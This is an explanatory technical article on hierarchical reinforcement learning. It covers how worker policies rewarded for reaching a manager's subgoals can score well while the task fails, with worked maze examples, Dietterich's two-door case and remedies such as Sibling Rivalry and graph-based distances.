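# How workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning satisfy subgoal rewards without serving the task

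## How does a manager direct a worker, and what is the worker rewarded for?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a higher-level learned policy, the manager, sets intermediate targets for a lower-level learned policy, the worker. The manager might choose a position a few metres away, and the worker then chooses the movements that should lead there. Dayan and Hinton tried this arrangement on a simple maze in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), and Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

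The manager is usually rewarded for performance on the task, and the worker for how well its movement fits the target the manager gives it. A worker can therefore earn a high reward without advancing the task. How this happens depends a good deal on the formula for the worker's reward.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment answers with a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the later it comes:

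G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

This gets difficult if, for example, a four-legged robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.99. If the exit is 300 steps away, the reward adds only about 0.05 to the return at the start. Worse, until the robot first reaches the exit by chance, every policy it has tried has a return of 0, so the robot has no basis for preferring one way of moving its legs over another.

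### One round between manager and worker

A hierarchy splits this problem between two policies. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a version called HIRO, in which one round runs as follows.

1. The manager reads the current state and outputs a subgoal, a state that the worker should bring about.
2. The subgoal stays in force for a fixed number of steps, the command period. At each of these steps the worker reads the state and the subgoal and outputs an action, such as a set of forces on the robot's joints.
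3. After each action a fixed formula compares the new state with the subgoal. The result is the worker reward, which papers usually call the intrinsic reward. The environment's own reward for the task, the task reward, does not enter the formula.
4. At the end of the command period the task rewards from all its steps add up to one reward for the manager, and the manager outputs the next subgoal.

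The manager's actions are subgoals, not joint movements, and the worker's behavior is part of the environment's response to those actions. If the manager sets a subgoal every ten steps, the exit that was 300 actions away is 30 manager decisions away. With the same discount factor applied once per decision, a reward of 1 at the exit has a discounted value of about 0.74 at the start instead of 0.05.

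The worker's reward does not depend on where the maze's exit is. If someone moved the exit to the opposite corner, the worker would earn the same reward as before for any given movement towards any given subgoal, and only the manager's calculations would change. This separation was deliberate from the beginning. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* calls the principle reward hiding. The manager decides what is worth doing, and must reward the level below for doing as it was told, whether or not the result satisfies the level above.

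Some systems mix the two rewards. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained their worker on a weighted sum of the task reward and the reward for following the manager, which they described as a softer approach than the original. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) also modifies the manager's reward, adding to the task reward a term that depends on the distance to the subgoal, to discourage subgoals that the worker can hardly reach. Systems also differ in timing and in the number of levels. In Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, a subgoal ends as soon as the level below reaches it or runs out of attempts, and there may be three levels instead of two. The discussion here assumes the plain version, with two levels and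 a worker that earns nothing from the task, because it shows most clearly what each worker reward does by itself.

### Three ways to score a step

Before scoring a step, the designer has to decide which features of the state count. A walking robot's full state includes every joint angle, but a subgoal might specify only its position on the floor. The features used to specify and compare subgoals make up the system's goal space. Below, s is the worker's position in that space before a step, s′ is its position after the step, and g is the subgoal.

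The *distance reward* is minus the straight-line (Euclidean) distance that remains after the step:

r = −‖s′ − g‖

The worker's reward is the negative of its distance to the subgoal, so it is never positive and reaches its maximum of 0 only at the subgoal. The reward depends on the worker's distance after a step, not on how much the step changed that distance. A step that reduces the distance from 5 to 4 earns −4, and so does a step that increases it from 3 to 4.

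The *direction reward* is the cosine of the angle between the step and the commanded direction d:

r = (s′ − s) · d / (‖s′ − s‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product in the numerator measures how closely the two vectors align, and the division removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for a step along the command, 0 for a step at right angles to it and −1 for a step in the opposite direction. FeUdal Networks uses a version that averages over several recent steps.

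The *arrival reward* depends only on whether the worker reaches the subgoal. It is 0 if the worker is within a set radius of the subgoal, called the tolerance, and −1 otherwise. Some designers use 1 and 0 instead. With 0 and −1, each step short of the subgoal lowers the return, so a shorter route has a higher return even without discounting. Levy and colleagues chose this version for the levels of their hierarchy that set subgoals because they wanted a reward that favours short paths.

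This made-up example compares the formulas. The worker is at (0, 0) and the subgoal is (3, 4), five units away. The commanded direction points straight at the subgoal. The tolerance is half a unit, and each step below is one unit long.

| Step from (0, 0) | Distance reward | Direction reward | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| to (0, 1), due north | −4.24 | 0.8 | −1 |
| to (0.6, 0.8), straight at the subgoal | −4 | 1 | −1 |
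| to (−0.6, −0.8), straight away from it | −6 | −1 | −1 |

After the step north, the worker still has 3 units to go in each direction, so its distance to the subgoal is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.24. The cosine for the same step is 4/5, because the subgoal was 4 units north of the worker and 5 units away in a straight line. The rewards based on distance and cosine rank the three steps in the same order. The arrival reward is −1 for all three, so the worker learns nothing about which way to go from a single step far from the subgoal.

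Learning works on returns, so whole routes matter more than single steps, and formulas that rank every step in the table the same way can still rank routes differently. Suppose the worker walks straight to (3, 4) in five unit steps. Without discounting, its distance rewards add up to −10, its direction rewards to 5 and its arrival rewards to −4. If it instead walks four steps north and then three east, with the commanded direction held fixed, it reaches the same point but scores −17.0 on distance and −6 on arrival. Its direction total is still 5, from four steps at 0.8 and three at 0.6. When all steps have the same length, the direction total depends only on how far the worker gets in the commanded direction, so the two extra steps don't lower it unless rewards are discounted or the command period ends too soon.

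### Why not pay the worker for the task?

The simplest alternative would be to train both levels on the task reward. The usual objection is that the task reward is rare in the maze, whereas a distance reward changes with almost every movement from the first step, so a robot that has never been near the exit can still learn to walk from it. Nachum and colleagues made this point for HIRO, which defines subgoals directly in terms of the robot's observations, such as positions and joint angles. They wrote that the worker gets a usable signal immediately, before it can reach any subgoal and before the task reward offers meaningful guidance. They contrasted this with systems that must first learn the space in which subgoals are defined.

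The argument is weaker for the arrival reward, which also gives no signal until the worker succeeds. It still holds in part, because a subgoal a few steps away is much easier to reach by accident than an exit 300 steps away. Levy and colleagues also added a way for the worker to learn from misses, by treating a place it did reach as though it had been the goal.

Another reason to give the worker its own reward is to keep the subgoal meaningful. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against training the manager and worker together as one network on the task reward, because the manager's output would then be just another internal variable, with no fixed relation to any place or direction. In the option-critic, a 2017 method that trains a set of lower-level policies on the task reward alone, training often ends with one policy running the whole episode or with control switching at every step, and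 in both cases the hierarchy no longer does anything useful. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, still lists a general remedy for this as an open problem.

A worker that has learned to reach positions, rather than to solve one maze, may also be useful in a new maze. Klissarov and colleagues count such transfer among the main benefits of hierarchy, along with better exploration and easier tracing of late rewards to the decisions that caused them.

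The task reward is still just as rare for the manager. If the robot never finds the exit, the manager has no basis for choosing between subgoals, and the worker gets good at reaching places that don't lead to the exit. Klissarov and colleagues consider this a weakness of feudal methods. They are also more guarded about the gains than the early papers were. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues reported that HIRO learned simulated navigation tasks that existing non-hierarchical methods could not solve. According to the 2025 overview, a hierarchical agent typically gives up some final performance to learn from less data, and working out a good hierarchy can take more work than solving the problem directly. A separate worker reward therefore seems sensible where useful task reward is scarce, but doubtful where it is plentiful.

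### Which rewards are in use now

All three forms are still in use, though not equally in hierarchies. Klissarov and colleagues give the cosine formula for FeUdal Networks, the Euclidean distance for HIRO and the work that followed it, and a sparse reward for reaching the goal in Hierarchical Actor-Critic. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey a wider field that includes agents with a single level. They call the reward for reaching the goal extremely sparse and inefficient to learn from, and present distance as the common workaround. Their distance measures include Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Their cosine compares the agent's state with the goal, often in a latent space (a set of features that a neural network has learned), whereas FeUdal Networks compares a movement with a command. They also describe learned estimates of travel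 distance (the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal) and scores for how well the agent's behaviour matches a goal described in words.

The arrival reward remains common in reinforcement learning with only one level. *DISCOVER* (2025), which is about choosing practice goals for an agent, uses a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) uses 1 within an explicit tolerance of the goal and 0 outside it.

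Recent papers on hierarchies treat the distance reward as the normal case, though neither overview counts how many systems use each formula. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) gives the negative Euclidean distance as the worker's reward in its general description of goal-conditioned hierarchies, where the worker takes a subgoal as an extra input. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) attributes the same measure to earlier algorithms and objects that the worker rarely has a straight path to its subgoal. It proposes keeping a distance reward but measuring the distance in a latent space that reflects which states connect to which.

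## How can a worker do its part perfectly and the task still fail?

A worker that receives no reward from the task has no reason to choose a helpful way of reaching its subgoal over a harmful one. Dayan and Hinton knew this when they proposed feudal learning, but accepted it to make learning faster.

### Hiding the reward and hiding the information

Under the reward hiding rule in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a manager rewards a worker for carrying out its order, even if the order was a mistake. A worker that fails to carry out its order earns nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal. Dayan and Hinton expected the rule to help most early in learning, when many of the manager's orders are useless but still give the worker practice.

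Their other principle, information hiding, limits what each level observes. The worker doesn't observe the task the manager received from the level above. The manager doesn't observe the worker's individual moves, only which large region of the maze the agent is in, whether the worker fulfilled the order and what that cost. This is expected to make the problem at each level smaller. In their illustration, the maze has 64 squares at the finest scale but only four regions at the level just below the top.

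On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, they compared the system with ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it then learned the way to the goal much faster than Q-learning. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

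Dayan and Hinton also reported drawbacks. The worker has to learn to obey every order the manager might give, including those that don't help with the task. At one square of the maze, the trained system tended to go north even though south was better, which they attributed to how they had divided the space. They conceded that a worker that knew its manager's own task could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every worker knew everything relevant to the task, each would face a problem as large as the original.

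### Best for each part, or best for the task

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) precisely defines this kind of loss. In its method, MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks, each with its own policy, a condition for ending, and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra number that rates each state in which the subtask can end. While a subtask runs, it also collects the task reward. A MAXQ worker's reward therefore includes the penalties for its own steps, but its only information about what its ending state is worth to the rest of the task comes from the pseudo-reward.

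Dietterich distinguished two standards for such a system:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total task reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

In his example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms connected by two doors. The goal is in the right room, and each move earns a reward of −1. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for either door. The other, GotoGoal, ends at the goal. The best policy for Exit is to walk to the nearest door. But the rest of the journey earns −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower one, so from some squares the robot leaves by the lower door even when the upper one would give a shorter route to the goal. The hierarchy allows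 a policy that always uses the upper door, but Exit's own reward doesn't favour it.

Here is a made-up case with the distances filled in. The subgoal is "leave the room", and each step costs the worker 1.

| | Steps to the door | Worker's return | Steps from door to target | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 3 | −3 | 12 | 15 |
| Door B | 5 | −5 | 6 | 11 |

The worker takes door A, which saves two steps inside the room but adds six outside it. The whole route takes 15 steps instead of 11, even though no other worker could get more reward from this subgoal.

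Dietterich's fix is to set each door's pseudo-reward to the value of the remaining journey. The worker's returns become −15 for door A and −11 for door B, so it takes door B. But someone has to know these values, and they change with the target. If the target moves to 6 steps from door A and 12 from door B, a worker with the old pseudo-rewards still takes door B and needs 17 steps. Without pseudo-rewards, it would have taken door A and needed 9.

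In 1995, Dean and Lin had already proposed a way to revise such guesses automatically, but it requires solving the whole hierarchy repeatedly. According to Dietterich, that is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. He preferred to accept recursive optimality, because a policy for leaving the room that ignores the target is quick to learn and works for any target, though it doesn't always take the best route.

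More training does not remove the loss. Dietterich proved that, under standard conditions on exploration and step sizes, his learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. In the two-door case, the worker therefore ends up taking door A every time. He also wrote that Dayan and Hinton's algorithm did not converge to any well-defined optimum. In AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), Diogo Carvalho summarises a later proof, from 2023, that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy, even though each manager's environment keeps changing as the worker below it learns. This proof resolves a concern about stability, but the worker's reward still doesn't depend on what happens after the subgoal, so a correct solution at the worker's level can still be door A.

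The task can also fail completely. Dietterich describes a variant of his two rooms in which the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the right-room subtask end successfully either at the goal or at a door. From most squares in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves the left room, then leaves the right room, and repeats this forever. Every subtask succeeds, but the robot never reaches the goal. Counting only the goal as success easily fixes this, but Dietterich warned that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex problems. In a larger maze, he had to specify that the subtask for leaving a hallway must end at a different intersection. Otherwise, the best policy for the subtask was to step back into the room the robot had just left.

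### What a subgoal leaves out

Dietterich noted that none of this arises if a subtask can end in only one state. That might seem to protect the systems described earlier, in which the manager names a particular position and not just "any door". But a position is usually only part of the state. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, show what difference this makes. They split the value of a choice u in a situation ω into three parts:

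Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

Qr is the expected reward during u, Qc the expected reward from then until the current subtask ends, and Qe the expected reward after that. MAXQ uses only Qr and Qc. Leaving out Qe doesn't change which choice is best if Qe is the same for every choice. In the two-door case, Qe is −12 for door A and −6 for door B, while Qr and Qc add up to −3 for door A and −5 for door B.

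Their example is a taxi driving to a given square. If only the taxi's position changes on the way, every route ends in the same state, and Qe can't affect the choice of route. If the state also includes the taxi's fuel level, different routes can end with different amounts of fuel, so Qe can affect the choice. Marthi and colleagues expected that in practice a subtask would rarely have only one possible end state. For example, a walking robot whose subgoal is a point on the floor can arrive slowly or at a run, early or late. It may have left a box in place or pushed it across the next doorway, and it may have crossed something dangerous on the way.

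The resulting loss in performance varies greatly. Marthi and colleagues tested a taxi on a 6-by-6 grid with two passengers, and the recursively optimal learner did only slightly worse than the hierarchically optimal ones. It was too willing to accept generous passengers bound for remote places, because it counted the fare but not the disadvantage of ending up far from the next passenger. Dietterich also found a small gap in one of his test problems, where ordinary Q-learning reached the goal in about one step fewer than his best hierarchical result.

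Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008), in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, built a case where the loss is large by adding fuel to Dietterich's two-room problem. The vehicle starts with five units and can refuel only in the left room. Each move uses one unit and gives a reward of −1, with a further −10 if the tank is empty, and reaching the goal gives 10. The subtask of leaving the left room takes no account of fuel needed later, so under the recursively optimal policy the vehicle leaves by the lower door without refuelling, for a total reward of −50. Under the hierarchically optimal policy, it refuels and leaves by the upper door, for a total of 3. From the reward rules, −50 corresponds to ten moves, the last five on an empty tank. Researchers designed these small problems to bring out the difference, so they show that the loss can be severe, but not that it usually is.

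The fuel example also connects Dayan and Hinton's two principles. If fuel doesn't affect the worker's reward, a designer can remove the fuel gauge from its observations to speed up learning without reducing that reward. But if the designer later wants to reward the worker for arriving with fuel, the gauge must first be put back. Schultink and colleagues proposed that the parent subtask give its child a subsidy for ending in a better state, and they point out that even this method would still produce the recursively optimal policy if the child could not observe fuel.

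### Telling the failures apart

Two gaps can separate a worker's reward from success at the task. The *reward gap* is between the worker's reward and the subgoal, and it lets the worker score well without reaching the subgoal. For example, a distance reward is almost as high just outside the tolerance as just inside it. The *subgoal gap* is between the subgoal and the task. The worker reaches the subgoal, but in a state from which the task is harder or impossible, because the subgoal did not include speed, time, fuel, other objects or hazards. All of Dietterich's examples above are subgoal gaps.

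From outside, either gap can look like a worker that hasn't learned enough or a manager that chose the wrong place. The remedies are different, though. Take a robot whose current subgoal is a doorway:

| What went wrong | Worker's return, compared with the best possible | Does it reach the doorway? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled worker | Low | Often not | More or better training |
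| Reward gap | High | No | A different formula for the worker reward |
| Subgoal gap | High | Yes, in a bad state | A more detailed subgoal, or a reward that depends on how the worker arrives |
| Bad choice by the manager | High | Yes, but the doorway leads nowhere useful | A different subgoal |

The comparison in the second column has to be with the best return possible for that subgoal, because with a distance reward, a low return may only mean that the doorway was far away.

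Whether a failure is a subgoal gap or a bad choice depends on which subgoals the manager can set. The 15-step route is a subgoal gap if "leave the room" is the only subgoal available, but a bad choice by the manager if it could have specified door B. A manager that can specify positions can avoid the two-door problem, but if its goal space contains only positions, it still can't specify a slow arrival or a full tank.

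The table also leaves out losses caused by the hierarchy itself. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a door that sticks, where a system free to choose each movement might have found the right push. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) analyses the loss from continuing a subtask until it ends when a better one has become available.

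Both gaps can be avoided. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that workers which maximise their own rewards also maximise the reward of the whole system if each worker's reward comes from its manager's advantage, a measure of how much better a decision turned out than expected. This gives up some of the separation that reward hiding was meant to provide. Other recent systems, including the one in *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keep that separation.

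Another way to limit the subgoal gap is to make subgoals so small that the worker has few ways to satisfy one and still do damage. *Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which cites Dietterich's decomposition as part of its motivation, trains a pair of models to operate a phone. The manager writes an instruction, such as to open the browser by clicking its icon, and the worker responds with a single action on the screen. The worker earns 1 if its action is of the same type as a reference action and in nearly the same place, and 0 otherwise. The drawback is that every training step needs a reference action, which Wu and colleagues generated with larger models and then checked manually.

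## Why does a worker rewarded for closeness get stuck behind a wall?

When a wall separates the worker from its subgoal, the worker can stand against the wall, two metres from the subgoal in a straight line, and earn a fairly high distance reward at every step without ever reaching the subgoal. This may be the worker's best choice or just a habit that training fails to break, depending on the length of the command period and how the designer adds up the rewards.

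### HIRO's worker reward

HIRO is the usual reference point for the distance reward, and Nachum and colleagues expressed its subgoals as changes. The manager outputs a vector g, and the worker should bring the state close to s + g by the end of the command period, where s is the state at the time of the command. As the worker moves, a fixed rule adjusts g so that the target stays in the same place:

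gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

If a robot on a line stands at 2 and receives g = 5, its target is 7. After a step to 3 the rule sets g to 4, and after a step back to 1 it would have set g to 6. The target is 7 in both cases. The worker reward is

rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

The expression between the bars is the adjusted g, so this is the usual distance reward, written in terms of changes.

Nachum and colleagues used all the positional observations of their simulated four-legged robot as the goal space, without separating the body's location from its joint angles. The manager could set subgoals that changed the robot's location by about 10 units along the floor, but its height by only 0.5 and its torso orientation by only 1, so location makes up most of the distance when the robot is far from the target. Close to the target, a half-unit error in posture alone lowers the reward as much as a half-unit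 error in location alone.

The reward formula depends only on the worker's state and the subgoal, not on what lies between them. The worker receives this reward at every step, so without discounting, its return over a command period of c steps is the negative sum of its distances from the subgoal. The final distance, which determines whether the worker has arrived, is only one of the c terms in that sum.

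In a hypothetical ten-step period, a worker that stays one unit from its subgoal throughout earns −10. Another worker waits three units away for five steps until a gate opens, then walks to the subgoal and stays there. Its distances are 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it earns −18. Only the second worker reaches the subgoal, but the first earns a higher return because it spends more time close by.

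### Twelve steps around the wall

In this made-up example, the worker is on a grid at (−1, 0) and its subgoal is at (1, 0). A wall between them fills the column x = 0 from y = −4 to y = 4. At each step the worker can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is.

The shortest route around the wall takes 12 steps: five north, two east and five south. During the first five steps, the worker's distance from the subgoal grows from 2 to about 5.4. The worker stays farther away than it started for the first nine steps and does not get closer than its starting distance until the eleventh. The distances along the route add up to about 38.6, whereas staying at the wall brings a penalty of 2 per step, or 24 over the same 12 steps.

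| Command period | Return for waiting | Return for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | −20 | −37.6 (still on the way) |
| 12 steps | −24 | −38.6 |
| 19 steps | −38 | −38.6 |
| 20 steps | −40 | −38.6 |
| 30 steps | −60 | −38.6 |

No free cell on the near side is closer to the subgoal than (−1, 0), so the worker can't do better than waiting there by moving along the wall. Setting out later doesn't help either, because it adds the penalty for waiting to the penalty for the detour. Waiting therefore maximizes the worker's reward for every command period up to 19 steps. Even with a period of 15 steps, three more than the walk requires, a perfect learner with unlimited training would stand at the wall. Discounting with γ = 0.99, the value in HIRO, raises the limit from 19 steps to 20.

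This result assumes that the worker's return ends with the command, but HIRO's doesn't. HIRO estimates the value of an action by adding the reward for the step to a discounted estimate for the next state and the adjusted subgoal. This estimate continues past the end of the command period. If the subgoal stayed in force forever, waiting at the wall would have a discounted return of −200, against about −36.9 for the detour, so a worker that waits has failed to discover the better route. Waiting forever would be optimal only with a discount factor below about 0.93.

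A designer who finds a worker stopped at a wall can't tell from its position alone whether the problem is the reward or the search. If the problem is the reward, more exploration only helps the worker reach the same spot sooner.

### When training can't find the way out

Even a reward that is highest at the goal can leave a learner stuck. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a reward of 1 if it ended an episode within a set tolerance of its goal, and otherwise the negative of its final distance from the goal. Every failure scored below 1, so reaching the goal was always best. In most of their experiments the agent received this reward only at the end of the episode, so walking away from the goal for a while did not in itself lower the reward.

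The agent still got stuck because the training methods Trott and colleagues used raise the probability of attempts that score better than the policy's usual ones. If the agent normally ends at a wall two units from the goal, nearly every variation on its route ends farther away and scores worse. Training then makes these variations rarer, so the agent is less likely to happen upon the way around the wall. Trott and colleagues call such a point a stable local optimum, meaning that policies that start near it converge to it with further training. In their simplest demonstration, an agent with five steps per episode moved along a warped circular track. The distance reward drew it to a point from which it would have had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

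Their remedy is to add an *anti-goal*, a place to avoid. Outside the tolerance, the reward becomes

r′ = min(0, distance to the anti-goal − distance to the goal)

An anti-goal placed by hand at the trap freed the agent on the circular track. In a new environment, though, nobody knows where the traps are, and a badly placed anti-goal can create another one. Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, therefore finds them from the policy's own behaviour:

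1. The current policy makes two independent attempts from the same start at the same goal.
2. The end point of each attempt becomes the anti-goal for the other.
3. The learner always trains on the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It trains on the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or if the two ended within a set distance ε of each other.

In the wall example, suppose the agent receives this reward at the end of each attempt. If both attempts end at (−1, 0), each scores −2, because it ends 2 units from the goal and 0 from the anti-goal, which is the other attempt's end point. If one attempt instead ends at (1, 5), on the far side of the wall, the plain distance reward would give it −5, much worse than the −2 for staying at the wall. The new reward gives it 0, the highest score short of success, because (1, 5) is about 5.4 units from the anti-goal and only 5 from the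 goal. With ε below 5.4, the learner also discards the attempt that stayed at the wall. Once the policy regularly reaches the goal, these corrections hardly matter, and the reward approaches a plain reward for reaching it.

Trott and colleagues tested a 10-by-10 maze where the agent received only its own coordinates and the goal's. Training on the plain distance reward never succeeded, and the agent settled in a corridor near the top. With Sibling Rivalry, the agent found the goal in all five runs. Hindsight relabelling, which Levy and colleagues used to let a worker learn from misses, succeeded in one of five runs, and a bonus for surprising experiences did about as badly.

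The agent also got stuck in two other tasks that had no walls. In one, it had to reproduce a pattern on a 13-by-13 grid by switching cells on and off, and its distance from the goal was the number of wrong cells. A correct series of switches never increases this distance. But early in training the agent acts almost at random, and a random switch usually makes the pattern worse, so it learned not to switch anything. In the other, a building task in Minecraft, it stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry avoided both failures. The agent also learned the grid task quickly with hindsight relabelling, which doesn't use paired attempts.

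The method works less well as the detour gets longer. In U-shaped mazes with the longest arms, nearly every point scored worse than the trap, and success depended on a careful choice of ε. A small ε made the agent explore too much and progress slowly, while a large one let it fall back into the trap.

### From a single agent to a worker

Most of these agents had no manager. The exception was a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, which had both a manager and a worker. Every 20 steps the manager chose a subgoal up to five units away in each direction, and the worker was rewarded for getting closer to it. Trott and colleagues trained the worker the same way throughout and varied only the manager's training, so the manager was the policy that got stuck. When the manager was trained with the plain distance reward, the robot never got past the wall. The robot reached the goal in all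 five runs when the manager was trained with Sibling Rivalry, in three with hindsight relabelling and in two with the bonus for surprise.

In 2018, HIRO solved a similar maze almost every time, although its task reward was also minus the distance to the target. Trott and colleagues suggest this was because HIRO trained on targets all over the maze and could progress from near ones to far ones, whereas their own systems trained only on targets at the far end. A distance reward is therefore less likely to leave a learner stuck if it can first learn to get round the corner by reaching easier goals.

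Workers face the same local optimum because it depends only on the wall and the straight-line distance. The usual worker reward makes the problem worse because the worker also loses reward at every step of the detour. If the reward in the grid example depended only on the worker's final distance from the subgoal, the detour would beat waiting for command periods of at least 11 steps, rather than at least 20.

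Sibling Rivalry itself is harder to transfer to a worker. It needs complete pairs of fresh attempts at the same goal, while HIRO trains its worker on stored experience from many different commands. The two attempts may not need to start from the same place, since different starting places did no harm in the two tasks where Trott and colleagues tried them. However, they never applied the method to a worker.

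Rewarding the worker for each reduction in distance, instead of for the distance itself, does not remove the local optimum. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) describes a maze with this kind of reward where the agent must first move away from its goal, which creates a local optimum that the paper calls difficult to escape.

### Measuring the route instead

A more direct fix is to replace the straight-line distance with the travel distance, which is 12 steps at the wall. Every step of the detour, including the first step north, shortens this distance by one, so the worker should set out immediately however long the command period is. Waiting for 12 steps would earn −144, while walking the detour would earn −66.

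Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested how much the choice of distance measure matters by itself. They argue that earlier comparisons, including the one by Trott and colleagues, couldn't separate the effect of a bad distance measure from that of how the agent received the reward. They therefore used potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a fixed function of the state and leaves the best policy unchanged. For that function, they used the negative of the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest path.

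Their agents had a single level and saw only part of a 9-by-9 grid. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening separated the start from the goal. The table gives the success rate averaged over the whole of training, with ten runs in each case:

| Added reward | View of 7 × 7 cells | View of 5 × 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% |
| Straight-line distance | 45% | 45% |
| Shortest-path distance | 84% | 79% |

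Adding a reward based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit over adding none. With the larger view, agents trained with this reward ran out of time without crossing the lava in 23% of test episodes, compared with 6% for agents rewarded by shortest-path distance. This supports the wall explanation quite directly, because both groups received the reward in the same way and only the distance measure differed.

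But a correct distance wasn't always enough. In a second task, which had a wall instead of lava and used the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path distance went round in loops and never learned the task, while all ten runs without any added reward learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus their formula gives an agent for staying far from the goal. Two of ten runs still looped when they reversed the bonus, so they consider the cause open. They mention that an agent with a narrow view might be unable to learn to predict a reward that depends on the whole map.

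They also computed the shortest paths from a complete map. A worker in an unknown building has no such map, so it has to estimate travel distances from experience.

### Building a graph from visited states

Two closely related methods do this with a graph, a record of which states the system has visited and which followed which. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* introduces one of them, G4RL. Whenever the robot reaches a state unlike any in the graph, G4RL adds a node and links it to the previous node. Repeated moves between two nodes strengthen their link. A neural network then learns to predict the strength of the link between any two states, including states not in the graph.

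Its successor, the G2QDR method in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, also links states that lie several steps apart on the robot's path, with weaker links for longer gaps. The worker's reward becomes

r = −‖s′ − g‖ + α C(s′, g)

where C is the predicted connection from the worker's new state to the subgoal and α sets its weight. If the links span at most ten steps, the graph has no direct link across the wall in the grid example, where the route takes 12. C should then be near zero at (−1, 0) and rise over the last part of the detour.

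But both methods keep the distance reward and add the new term to it. With a command period of 15 steps, waiting at the wall earns −30 and the detour earns −38.6, so the connection terms along the detour would have to total at least 8.6 more than those at the wall. If α is too small for that, waiting is still optimal.

*From Connectivity to Rewards* tested the terms for the worker and the manager separately in four hierarchies: HIRO and three later systems called HRAC, HESS and HLPS. The manager's term favours subgoals with a strong connection to the current state. These are the average final success rates over ten runs, in two mazes where the task reward was sparse:

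| System and maze | Original | Worker term only | Manager term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO, U-shaped | 72% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| HIRO, W-shaped | 53% | 58% | 63% | 66% |
| HRAC, U-shaped | 74% | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| HRAC, W-shaped | 59% | 69% | 72% | 70% |
| HESS, U-shaped | 80% | 92% | 87% | 95% |
| HESS, W-shaped | 74% | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| HLPS, U-shaped | 78% | 88% | 91% | 95% |
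| HLPS, W-shaped | 76% | 81% | 79% | 83% |

Changing only the worker's reward raised average success in all eight comparisons, by between 5 and 13 points. This is the most direct evidence here that straight-line distance holds back workers in real hierarchies. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in the W-shaped maze. Success rates for the whole system also don't measure how often a worker stood at a wall. Outside the mazes, the worker term had mixed effects. With HESS, for example, it lowered success from 53% to 47% in a task where a robot arm pushes an object.

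In the older G4RL experiments, the manager's term helped more, particularly with sparse task rewards, while the worker's term mostly refined local movement. In the newer table, each term used alone beats the other in four of the eight rows. The graph also takes time to build and search. Adding G4RL roughly doubled the running time, but checking for new states less often removed much of the increase with little loss in success.

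G2QDR phases in its extra rewards gradually and removes them before training ends. Early on, the graph covers only a small region and its links are unreliable, and using the full reward from the start slowed learning. G2QDR later removes the extra rewards to return to the original problem, because they change which policy is best. The graph can lead the worker to routes it would otherwise have missed, but the worker finishes training on the original straight-line distance reward, which can make waiting at a wall optimal.

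### How a learned distance can be wrong

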